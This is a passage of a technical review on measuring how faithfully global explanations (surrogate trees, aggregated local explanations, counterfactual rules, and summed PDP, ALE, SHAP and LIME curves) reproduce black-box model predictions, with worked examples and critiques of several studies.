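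The team simulated three kinds of data, trained black boxes on 1,000 rows, fitted the four surrogates to their predictions, and repeated this 100 times. They measured fidelity by $R^2$ on 500 test rows, and size by the number of leaves. For stability they used the Rand index, the share of pairs of data points that two trees either both put in one region or both separate. This index also needs a baseline, because two unrelated partitions into 16 equal regions would score 0.88, as most pairs are separated in both. The team therefore compared only trees with equal numbers of leaves.

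In the smooth scenario, the outcome was $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$ plus noise, so the effect of $x_2$ changes gradually with $x_3$. With the loosest stopping rules and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, as the black box, all four surrogates reached a test $R^2$ of about 0.99 with 13 or 14 leaves on average. The number of leaves varied more from run to run for SLIM and GUIDE (8 to 17) than for MOB (11 to 15). In the second scenario, the slope of $x_2$ jumped between four groups. SLIM and GUIDE found the groups and, under the same stopping rule, used exactly four leaves every time. MOB and CTree tended to split on $x_2$ itself, which took many more leaves and still gave lower fidelity. When the data mixed both kinds of interaction, SLIM and GUIDE had slightly better fidelity for their size, but MOB and CTree were more stable.

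Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB or CTree for smooth interactions. An analyst rarely knows in advance whether a black box contains subgroups or smooth interactions, so it makes sense to fit one algorithm from each pair. The simulations had at most four features, and all four algorithms could do worse on real models.

### The same black box, a different tree

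A surrogate tree's stability matters because readers interpret its splits. Quite different trees can imitate the same black box equally well, so a first split on income may reflect the sample used to grow the tree rather than how the black box uses income.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, attacked this by generating more data. The black box will label any number of synthetic inputs, so the program can keep drawing them until the best split beats its rivals reliably. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two candidate splits on the criterion that the tree minimizes, and $\sigma^2/n$ the variance of the estimated gap with $n$ inputs. A fresh sample will probably favor the same split if

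$$n > \frac{2\sigma^2 z_\alpha^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ depends on the accepted risk of a different choice (1.28 for a risk of 10%). Halving the gap quadruples the number of inputs, so near-ties are very expensive.

In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues trained one random forest and extracted a five-layer tree from it 100 times. They capped the synthetic inputs at 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 per split. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of labels on average, and raising the cap did not significantly change this fidelity score. The cap did affect the trees' structure, which could not have been detected from fidelity alone. All 100 repetitions produced the same tree only at the highest cap.

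Zhou and colleagues then tried a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 respondents. With up to 500,000 synthetic respondents per split, 86 of 100 repetitions produced the same tree. Each respondent answers at most five questions, and the tree agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. But they controlled only the variation that comes from the synthetic data. A new set of real patients would produce a different forest, and perhaps a different tree.

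They add that an unstable tree is acceptable for some purposes. If a clinic discards the forest and diagnoses with the tree, the tree correctly describes how the clinic decides, even if some of the splits arose by chance. But the splits should be reproducible if the clinic keeps the forest and uses the tree to explain it.

The coefficients of linear surrogates have the same problem. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to the features with the highest SHAP scores and refitted it on resampled data. Fidelity was moderate on both California house prices and concrete strength, but the coefficients were stable on concrete strength and less stable on house prices than on any other dataset tested. Fidelity and coefficient stability therefore have to be measured separately.

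### Reporting fidelity against size

Reporting fidelity for only one tree doesn't show whether a smaller tree would have done nearly as well. SLIM's results in the smooth scenario, with XGBoost as the black box, show what a fuller report could contain. The last column gives a reference value calculated from the formula that generated the data. A single linear model with no splits would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.85.

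| Smallest improvement that justifies a split | Leaves, mean (range) | Test $R^2$ | Skill relative to one linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.3 (2–6) | 0.963 | about 0.75 |
| 10% | 7.3 (2–14) | 0.981 | about 0.88 |
| 5% | 14.3 (8–17) | 0.991 | about 0.94 |

The two-leaf and fourteen-leaf trees have almost the same $R^2$, but the skill column shows that the two-leaf tree has a quarter of the linear formula's error, while the fourteen-leaf tree has only about 6% of it. Whether that reduction justifies a tree too large to take in at a glance depends on the reader, but the report should at least show the trade-off.

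An explanation's content can change with its size. In the house-price model, a greedy tree with two leaves reproduces 51% of the variance, one with four leaves 71%, and one with eight leaves 83%. Location first appears in the eight-leaf tree. A linear formula with two terms reproduces all of the variance, so another type of surrogate is also worth trying before adding leaves. The report should give the agreement in each leaf of the chosen tree, because a reader who looks up one kind of applicant relies on one leaf.

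### Explanations assembled from local ones

An analyst can generate hundreds of local explanations and condense them instead of fitting one surrogate to everything. Submodular pick, the selection step in SP-LIME, gives each feature a global importance and then chooses a few cases whose explanations together cover the important features. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that its inventors compared it only with showing users random cases; no one had tested the importance score itself.

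For text, that score is the square root of a word's summed absolute attributions, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of document $i$. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 2,500 documents and "goalie" has a weight of 0.5 in 20. Then "the" scores 5 and "goalie" scores 3.2. Van der Linden and colleagues proposed two alternatives, called GALE. One averages a word's weight over the documents that contain it, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "goalie". The other lowers the original score of words whose weights are spread over many classes.

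A list of important words makes no predictions, so the team scored it by deletion. They removed words from each document in the order of the global ranking and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \operatorname*{mean}_i \big[f(x_i) - f(x_i^{(k)})\big],$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is document $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words. Random deletion was the baseline. On a sentiment task and a 20-topic news task, LIME's own global importance did only slightly better than random, and the first words removed mattered no more than average. Both alternatives did clearly better. As all three rankings used the same local explanations, the fault must lie in how LIME combined them.

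Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, keep a few of the local models themselves. They start with about 500 local explanations that can make predictions, and add one at a time to a "proxy set" $S$, always choosing the one that helps most. One of their targets is coverage, the share of cases for which at least one proxy comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the black box:

$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{ j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) \le \varepsilon \Big\}\Big|.$$

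This step-by-step selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In tests on twelve datasets, as few as five proxies often matched the average error of the full set.

High coverage alone is easy to achieve, because coverage is calculated using whichever proxy best matches the black box's known answer. For a yes-or-no model, the two proxies "always yes" and "always no" cover every case. Error on new cases is a sounder test, because the proxy must be chosen without knowing that answer. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the proxy that belongs to the most similar training case. They call the resulting error "fidelity", so lower is better in their charts. On the Adult census data, a single linear model for everyone had a lower test error than even the full set of local explanations, although it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of cases. Evaluations should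 compare any assembled explanation with this kind of single model.

Other methods leave part of the population unexplained. Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, choose local models that cover as many patients as possible while keeping the fidelity of the worst model above a set minimum. They report 90% fidelity at 40–50% coverage, against 70% at full coverage for earlier global methods. Out of 100 patients, at 45% coverage, their explanation matches the black box for about 40, differs from it for about 5 and gives no answer for 55. The global explanation matches it for 70 and differs for 30. Neither is better in general, and a fidelity figure means very little without its coverage.

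### Global counterfactual rules

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the model's prediction. The global version is a short list of such changes for whole groups, for example "applicants under 30 with one card: reduce the balance below $2,000". *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) introduced AReS, which learns two-level rules. An outer condition selects a subgroup, and an inner rule prescribes the change. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) scores AReS by recourse accuracy, the share of people with an unfavorable prediction for whom the prescribed change works, and by average cost. The average includes only people for whom the change works, so a method can achieve a low average cost by failing everyone who needed a high-cost change.

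Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, get their rules from a surrogate. Their method, T-CREx, grows a tree on the black box's outputs and treats every node as a candidate rule $R$. It keeps the largest regions that satisfy two thresholds:

$$\text{feasibility}(R) = P(x \in R) \ge \rho, \qquad \text{accuracy}(R) = P\big(f(x) \in Y^* \mid x \in R\big) \ge \tau,$$

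where $Y^*$ is the desired output. Each person then gets the rule that requires the fewest feature changes, and a second tree summarizes who gets which rule. On nine datasets, the version with $\tau = 0.99$ had the most accurate rules on eight. The team also scored how many features must change, how long the rules are, how often different people get the same rule, and running time. They acknowledge that some rules are useless as advice. One for a diabetes model requires an age of 30.5 or less.

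In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods under one protocol and measured validity, the share of people whose prediction changes. AReS scored 0.17 on the Adult data. Two newer global methods, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, scored at or near 1. T-CREx proposed small, realistic changes but had very low success rates.

That last result need not contradict the accuracy that Bewley and colleagues report, because the studies used different black boxes and the two scores measure different things. T-CREx's accuracy describes cases that are already in the region, while validity describes people who move there. The two can differ widely. In the house-price example, about 7% of houses satisfy the rule "have a room count more than 1.5 standard deviations above average", and the model gives about 99% of those an above-average price, because houses with many rooms are large.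 But adding rooms to a small house without enlarging it doesn't change its predicted price, since the model ignores rooms. A test of counterfactual rules therefore has to make the prescribed change and query the black box again.

### What high agreement leaves unproved

An ordinary fidelity test can miss a surrogate's error because of the same correlation. If area and rooms had a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the surrogate that wrongly uses rooms in place of area would reproduce 98% of the variance in the black box's predictions, up from 85%. The error would show up in houses where rooms and area vary separately, but not in more test houses from the same population, which is one reason to test surrogates on other populations as well.

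Agreement in predictions also doesn't determine a surrogate's coefficients. Burger varied how LIME drew its synthetic inputs for 250 people in the Adult data. The coefficients changed without comparable changes in how well the surrogates matched the black box on held-out inputs.

Testing on a sample also cannot rule out rare disagreements. Even if the lender's tree and its black box agree on all 10,000 test applications, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence), and those cases could all belong to one small group of applicants. An exact conversion can in principle remove this doubt for random forests and boosted trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "born-again trees", a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts such a model into the smallest single tree with identical outputs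 on every input. Finding that tree and checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest are both NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves them efficiently in all cases. The smallest exact tree may also be far too large to read.

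## Rebuilding the model's predictions from curves and attributions

A surrogate tree gives a prediction for any applicant, so an analyst can compare its predictions with the black box's row by row. Partial dependence curves and tables of SHAP values don't give predictions for new applicants, so an analyst has to define a way to compute predictions from them before measuring their fidelity.

People usually read such explanations by looking up each feature's effect and adding the effects. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used this sum as a predictor and scored it against neural networks. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) also treats the sum of an explainer's contributions as its prediction. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by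 the Predictors They Induce*, applied the idea to four explanation methods, worked out when adding is optimal, and tested the score on deliberately ruined explanations.

### From curves to predictions

Selbæk and Hammer's procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the explanation on training data only, as one curve per feature.
2. Center each curve by subtracting its average over the training rows.
3. For a new row, read each curve at that row's feature value, and add the readings to the black box's average prediction.
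4. Do this for every row of a test set, and compute $R^2$ against the black box's own predictions.

With $c_j$ for the centered curve of feature $j$ and $\bar f$ for the average prediction, the predictor is

$$g(x) = \bar f + \sum_{j} c_j(x_j).$$

Only the level $\bar f$ in $g$ is fitted. If a flexible learner combined the readings instead, it could relearn interactions or compensate for a badly estimated curve, and the explanation's score would partly measure the learner's skill. In the house-price model, the partial dependence curves are lines with slopes 2, 1 and 0. Their sum is $f$ itself, so they score 1 even though area and rooms are correlated.

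SHAP and LIME explain single rows, so they need an extra step. For each feature, Selbæk and Hammer sort the explained rows into 20 bins of about equal size, average the attributions in each bin, and join the averages with straight lines. LIME gives a slope for each row, so before averaging, Selbæk and Hammer multiply each slope by the distance between the row's value and the feature's mean.

They warn against the obvious shortcut of predicting a new row from its neighbors' total SHAP values. A row's SHAP values always add up to the black box's prediction minus its average prediction, so the shortcut averages the black box's predictions for nearby rows. Invented attributions with the same totals would get the same score.

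Software can also cause errors in the conversion. In regression mode, the reference LIME program stores its coefficients under one label and a sign-flipped copy under another, and the label a user would naturally pick holds the flipped copy. Selbæk and Hammer check for this error by running LIME on a model known to increase with one feature and confirming the sign. They explain classifiers on the probability scale because tree ensembles often output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. On one dataset, 60% of predictions were exactly 0 or 1, and the arbitrary cutoff needed to keep the log-odds finite lowered the $R^2$ of the summed curves to −2.11. A lender who scores explanations in log-odds, as in the earlier example, should report how many predictions the cutoff affects.

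### When adding partial dependence curves is optimal

If the features are independent, no other sum of single-feature functions comes closer to the black box, in mean squared error, than the summed partial dependence curves. The proof is short. Let $r = f(X) - g(X)$ be what the sum misses. With independent features, a PDP's average over all rows is the same as an average over only those rows that really have the value, so the curve equals $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j]$. The other centered curves average to zero whatever $X_j$ is. Therefore

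$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid X_j] = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] - c_j(X_j) = 0 .$$

So $r$ is uncorrelated with every function of one feature, and with every sum of such functions. For any rival sum $a(X)$, the cross term vanishes and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-a)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(g-a)^2\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[r^2\big].$$

For the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and standard normal, the PDP of $x_1$ is the line $x_1$, because $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ both average to zero over $x_2$. By symmetry, the PDP of $x_2$ is $x_2$. The sum of the two curves omits $x_1x_2$, which has variance 1. Since $f$ has variance 3, the score is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, for example, the curves sum to 2, but the model predicts 3. No other pair of curves would do better on average, so the missing third is due to the model's interaction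 term rather than a fault in the PDPs.

Selbæk and Hammer call this reachable share $R^2_{\text{add}}$ and present the underlying identity as known. Hegland and Pestov had already shown in *Additive models in high dimensions* that their additive approximation is optimal for independent variables but not necessarily for dependent ones. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) identifies partial dependence with the first terms of the functional ANOVA, which splits a function into single-feature effects, pairwise interactions and so on. The unexplained part also has a precedent in Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl's interaction strength. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) describes this as a measure of what remains after the average main effects of all features, which are taken from ALE curves.

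The theorem adds a way to interpret a low score. If a sum of PDPs scores 0.67 on a model with independent features, the analyst knows that the model contains interactions and that better curves won't help.

### Scores on real and synthetic data

The study used 13 public datasets, eight for classification and five for regression, with 270 to 8,192 rows each and subjects such as spam, wine quality and the strength of concrete. Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, gradient boosting, a neural network and a support vector machine on each dataset, and repeated everything over 20 random splits. They left out datasets in which more than 60% of the columns take only two values, because any curve on such a column is a straight line.

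They also built nine synthetic designs, each with 2,000 rows and eight features. Five have independent features, and the share of the signal's variance due to interactions rises across them from zero to three quarters. Three have correlated features, with correlations of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, and one is a regression variant. They report 2,000 combinations of dataset, model family and split, calculated as 25 × 4 × 20, although the 13 real and nine synthetic datasets total only 22. The real datasets account for 1,040 of the combinations.

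The table gives average $R^2$ against the black box's predictions on the real data. The second column of scores gives the results after rescaling each curve by a single coefficient, fitted by least squares. The last column is for a check described later.

| Method | Curves as given | One coefficient fitted per curve | Curve values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
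| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

When each dataset is counted once, SHAP leads PDP by 0.096 and ALE by 0.085, and both differences are statistically significant ($p = 0.019$ after correction for six comparisons). ALE and PDP do not differ significantly ($p = 0.78$). LIME ranks last, but much of its deficit comes from the scale of its curves. LIME penalizes large coefficients in its local models, which flattens the curves, and stretching them recovers 0.22.

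SHAP scored lower than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average ($p = 0.005$). The theorem predicts this, since SHAP can at best reproduce the PDP when features are independent, and the binning adds a little noise. On real data, SHAP scored higher than PDP on 12 of 13 datasets. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking is "entirely a dependence phenomenon". The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, because the synthetic designs and real datasets differ in many ways besides dependence.

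Tan and colleagues' older results are less favorable to SHAP. They averaged SHAP values at each distinct feature value, without bins, and added a baseline missing from the table above, an additive model fitted directly to the network's outputs. The table below gives root-mean-square errors (lower is better) for large networks, with the better of two fitted versions of this additive model in the first column. The units differ between rows.

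| Dataset | Fitted additive model | Summed SHAP curves | Summed PDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loan scores | 1.71 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 1.75 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| FICO credit data | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

SHAP beats PDP on two datasets, loses on two and ties on one. On the loan data, both have more than twice the error of the fitted model, so neither set of curves is close to the best additive description of that network.

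Selbæk and Hammer removed the telescope data from the newer study because one support vector machine's PDPs did so badly that they dominated every average. They disclose this and admit that the removal discards evidence for their own thesis. PDP's figure of 0.702 therefore leaves out its worst known case.

### Does the binning favor SHAP?

Binning averages the attributions of only the rows that have a given feature value, whereas a PDP sets the feature to that value in every row and averages the predictions, including those for combinations that never occur. If features are correlated, this difference alone could make SHAP more accurate at rebuilding the model's predictions.

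The two-feature example shows how. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now have correlation $\rho$. The PDPs are still straight lines. The SHAP value of $x_1$ for one row, computed with the marginal shortcut, is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho,$$

because a Shapley value contains the feature's own effect plus an equal share of each interaction, as Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, explain. Among rows with a given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$, so the binned curve becomes $x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2 - 1)$. It has acquired a bend that reflects how $x_2$ moves with $x_1$. The ALE curve is exactly the same. (Apley's formula for the product term, given earlier, lacks the factor ½. By his own definition, the average slope at $z$ is $\rho z$, which accumulates to $\rho z^2/2$.)

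| Predictor for $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ | $R^2$, correlation 0 | $R^2$, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed PDPs | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| Summed ALE curves | 0.667 | 0.994 |
| Summed SHAP curves, binned | 0.667 | 0.994 |
| Best possible sum of curves | 0.667 | 0.996 |

SHAP leads in the last column only because of the rows it averages over. Averaging the same formula over all combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would remove the bend and give the PDP. The table also shows why $R^2_{\text{add}}$ is not an upper bound when features are dependent. On the real data, 48% of the scores for methods other than PDP exceeded it. An additive model fitted to the black box, as in Tan and colleagues' baseline, is a better guide to the highest score that was reachable.

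Selbæk and Hammer anticipated the objection and ran a control in which they put the black box's own predictions through the same bins, without using any explanation. Adding the resulting curves counts shared information repeatedly. In the house-price model the curves would be $2x_1$, $x_2$ and $1.8x_3$, and their sum scores only 0.35, so the comparison needs a fitted coefficient for each curve. On that basis the control averaged 0.781 on the real data, against 0.805 for PDP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. It scored below all three in every model family, although the difference from ALE could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). Selbæk and Hammer infer that SHAP's advantage "lies in the attributions".

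The control shows that binning alone can't produce SHAP's score, but not that SHAP would keep its lead over PDP without binning. In the example above, it would lose that lead. The fitted coefficients also reduce SHAP's lead from 0.096 to 0.018, so about four fifths of it comes from the size of the curves rather than their shape. A more direct control would use the individual curves that make up each PDP, read each row's curve at the row's own value, and bin those readings the way the SHAP values are binned.

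A second check showed that the software's default setting does not explain the result. TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree models, has a marginal and a conditional variant, and their scores differed by less than 0.001 on average.

Why ALE did no better than PDP on real data is still unknown. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE benefits from the way it handles dependence but does worse when features interact. Yet the example has both strong dependence and an interaction, and ALE matches SHAP there. Estimation error could also explain the result, since an ALE curve adds up many small differences along with their errors. Nobody has tested either explanation on these data.

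### Using the refit to detect dependence

The theorem implies that with independent features, fitting a coefficient to each PDP cannot improve the sum. Selbæk and Hammer propose using the improvement on unseen data as a sign of dependence between features that takes little computation to obtain. In their independent designs, the improvement stayed within 0.4% of zero for three model families, though random forests got worse by 1.5% to 4.1%. With a correlation of 0.60, the improvement ranged from 4% to 18%. With a correlation of 0.85, it ranged from 4% for random forests to 59% for neural networks.

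They think the spread comes from how models behave on rare combinations of features. A tree ensemble can only return averages of values from its leaves, while a neural network can extrapolate to extreme values and distort the size of the PDP. They did not test this, but the scores are consistent with it. At a correlation of 0.85, the unfitted PDP sum scored 0.905 for the random forest and 0.541 for the network.

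A large gain from fitting the coefficients is a warning sign, but PDPs can also score poorly when the gain is small. In the two-feature example with correlation 0.9, the best coefficients are exactly 1, so the gain is zero, yet the PDPs score 0.677 where 0.996 is possible. Selbæk and Hammer say that leaving the coefficients unfitted lowers $R^2$ by 1% to 2% at correlations typical of real tabular data. Their results on real datasets don't support this, since fitting raised PDP's average from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15%.

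### Ruined explanations as a test of the score

A score could be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. To rule this out, Selbæk and Hammer replaced each explanation with a null explanation, which looks similar but carries no information. One version shuffles the values along each curve, so the effects keep their sizes but are matched to the wrong feature values. Another replaces the curve with random noise of the same amplitude.

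In the house-price model, shuffled curves vary as much as the true ones and are unrelated to them, so the squared error is about twice the variance of $f$ and $R^2$ is about −1. In the study, $R^2$ fell below zero for all four methods (last column of the results table). It fell least for LIME, but only because LIME's curves are nearly flat, and a sum of nearly flat wrong curves is close to predicting the mean. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In a graded version of the test, the score dropped steadily as the noise added to each curve rose from 0.1 to 4 times the curve's amplitude, crossing zero between one and two times.

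Random explanations have served as a worst-case reference before, as *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) recounts. They also help readers interpret other scores. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how well SHAP ranks features by a model's sensitivity to them. The average rank correlation was 0.63 on California house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, where the chemical features are correlated. Random attributions scored about zero, so even the low wine-quality score is above the random baseline.

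### Which metrics notice the damage

The same method can test any faithfulness metric. If someone damages an explanation by a known amount, the metric should rank the original above the damaged version. Selbæk and Hammer tested their own score and five established ones this way.

*Faithfulness correlation* sets random groups of features to a baseline value and correlates the resulting change in the model's output with the sum of those features' attributions (*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Selbæk and Hammer used 50 groups, each with 30% of the features, and the training mean as the baseline.

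*Infidelity* comes from Yeh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It applies a random change $I$ to the input and compares the actual change in output with the one that the attributions $\phi$ imply:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower scores are better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the score depends on the chosen distribution of changes, and that a different attribution is optimal for each distribution.

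*Max-sensitivity*, from the same 2019 paper, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|.$$

*Complexity* is the entropy of the attributions' absolute values, each divided by their total. It is low when a few features account for most of the total. *Sparseness* measures the same concentration with the Gini index, and higher values are better.

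The table gives the share of cases in which each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one. Guessing would give 50%. Noise is expressed in multiples of each curve's amplitude.

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| $R^2$ of the summed curves | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
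| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Complexity and sparseness scores were usually better for the damaged version. Noise tends to inflate the effect of some feature at random, which concentrates the credit. In the house-price model, an explanation that gives all the credit to the number of rooms has the best possible complexity score and is completely wrong. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) lists complexity separately, as a stand-in for how easily people can understand an explanation. But when a benchmark shows complexity beside faithfulness, readers may count every good score in the explanation's favor.

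Infidelity detected heavy noise but gave better scores to the shuffled curves in about two thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer argue that the metric mostly tests the magnitude of attributions, which shuffling preserves. A more specific cause may be that the formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, as if the attribution were a slope, whereas a SHAP value is a contribution. For a house of average size, the correct SHAP value for area is 0, but the model's slope is 2. If area and location undergo small independent changes of equal variance, the average infidelity is 10 times that variance for both the correct and the shuffled SHAP values, and 5 times for an explanation of all zeros. Infidelity may work well for gradients, which are slopes, but this result is a reason not to apply it to contributions without converting them first.

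Max-sensitivity did well because every kind of damage in this test makes the curves more jagged, and jagged curves change quickly. This has little to do with faithfulness. The 2019 paper acknowledges that a constant explanation has the best possible max-sensitivity but may be meaningless. If Selbæk and Hammer had flattened the curves instead of roughening them, the damaged version would have scored better on this metric.

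The test found no significant difference between the remaining two scores, faithfulness correlation and the $R^2$ of the summed curves ($p = 0.37$), and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their $R^2$ score is better. The two scores differ on a kind of damage that the test left out. If all the curves in the house-price model are twice as steep as they should be, faithfulness correlation is still perfect, because a correlation ignores scale, but $R^2$ falls from 1 to 0. That error matters to a reader who wants to know how much a larger floor area adds to the price. When the scores were used to rank the four explanation methods for one model and split, the $R^2$ score had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation, 0.43 with infidelity and close to zero with the other three scores.

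### What an additive reading cannot see

Shuffled curves are easy to catch, but a plausible false explanation is harder. The false surrogate from earlier, which uses rooms in place of area, scores 0.85 when written as curves, higher than SHAP's average of 0.798 on the real data.

The additive reading also discards what an explanation conveys about interactions. For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, each of a row's two SHAP values contains half the product. From a scatter plot of these values, a careful reader could see that the contribution of $x_1$ depends on something besides $x_1$, but binning averages this away. Selbæk and Hammer could add curves for pairs of features, and their theorem extends to these, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so someone would have to choose which to keep, which is a kind of fitting.

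They also scored the summed curves against the real outcomes, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The black boxes averaged 0.917, the SHAP curves 0.895, PDP 0.890, ALE 0.870 and LIME 0.845. They argue that these results support keeping an accurate black box and explaining it, contrary to Cynthia Rudin's view that people should use models they can read directly for high-stakes decisions. But an additive model fitted to the outcomes scored 0.900, higher than any of the explanations, and its curves are the model itself, so there is no need to test whether they are faithful. Even a plain linear model, at 0.883, beat ALE and LIME. The black boxes' advantage of 0.017 over the additive model presumably comes largely from interactions, which the curves leave out.

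Herbinger and colleagues' GADGET algorithm splits the data into regions much as GRANITE does, which can recover some interactions. In their example, the slope of $x_1$ is 3 when $x_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise, the model also adds $x_3$, and all features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Summed PDPs reproduce only 10% of the variance. On a neural network trained on this example, GADGET split at $x_3 \approx 0$ and removed about 98% of the variation in the effect of $x_1$. With separate PDPs on each side of zero, the sum reproduces the underlying formula exactly. SHAP values do the same only if they are recomputed within each region. If the analyst just sorts the original values into two groups, the slopes come out at 1.5 instead of 3, and the sum reaches an $R^2$ of 0.775.

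## Checking importance rankings and curves against known answers

An analyst can't rebuild the black box's output from a feature ranking, because a ranking makes no predictions. The usual substitute is a removal test, like the one van der Linden and colleagues ran on words, in which the analyst removes the highest-ranked features and measures how much worse the model does. The analyst can scramble those features and keep the trained model, or delete their columns and train a new one. The two versions give very different results when features duplicate each other.

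Suppose the outcome is $y = x_1$, where $x_1$ is standard normal, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The black box $f(x) = x_1$ has zero error and does not use $x_2$, so a correct explanation ranks $x_1$ first and a wrong one ranks $x_2$ first. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the expected squared error to $\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - \tilde x_1)^2] = 2$, where $\tilde x_1$ is the shuffled value. Deleting $x_1$ and retraining leaves the error at zero, because the new model predicts from $x_2$.

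| Test | Squared error if $x_1$ ranks first | Squared error if $x_2$ ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top feature, keep the model | 2 | 0 |
| Delete the top feature, retrain | 0 | 0 |
| Delete both features, retrain | 1 | 1 |

Retraining can't separate the two explanations at any step. This is the right result for deciding which measurement to stop collecting, since either one will do, but it doesn't show which column the black box uses.

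### Removing pixels and retraining

The case for retraining a model after removing some of its inputs comes from image classifiers. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) started with a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average color cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from showing the network pictures unlike any it had seen, and much less from lost information.

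ROAR (remove and retrain) tests heat maps, which assign an importance to every pixel of a picture. For each picture in the training and test sets, the program blanks the pixels that the heat map ranks highest, from 10% to 90% of the picture. It then trains five networks from scratch and records their accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are blanked, the better the score. In 2018, three widely used methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a heat map did much better, but a third, classic SmoothGrad, did worse than a single heat map.

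Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on a case with a known answer, which has 16 features:

$$x_j = d_j\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{10}\,(a_j z + \epsilon_j) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, 16.$$

The label is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Only the first four of the $a_j$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. The paper tests the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features on top. As those features were removed, the accuracy of a least-squares model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone. The paper concludes that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

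The fall in accuracy can also be read as a correct finding about the trained model. In the formula, the same noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, and a least-squares model uses the 12 "uninformative" ones to estimate that noise and subtract it, so the model depends on them. Retraining shows that a model can do without them, because the four informative features can be combined to cancel the noise.

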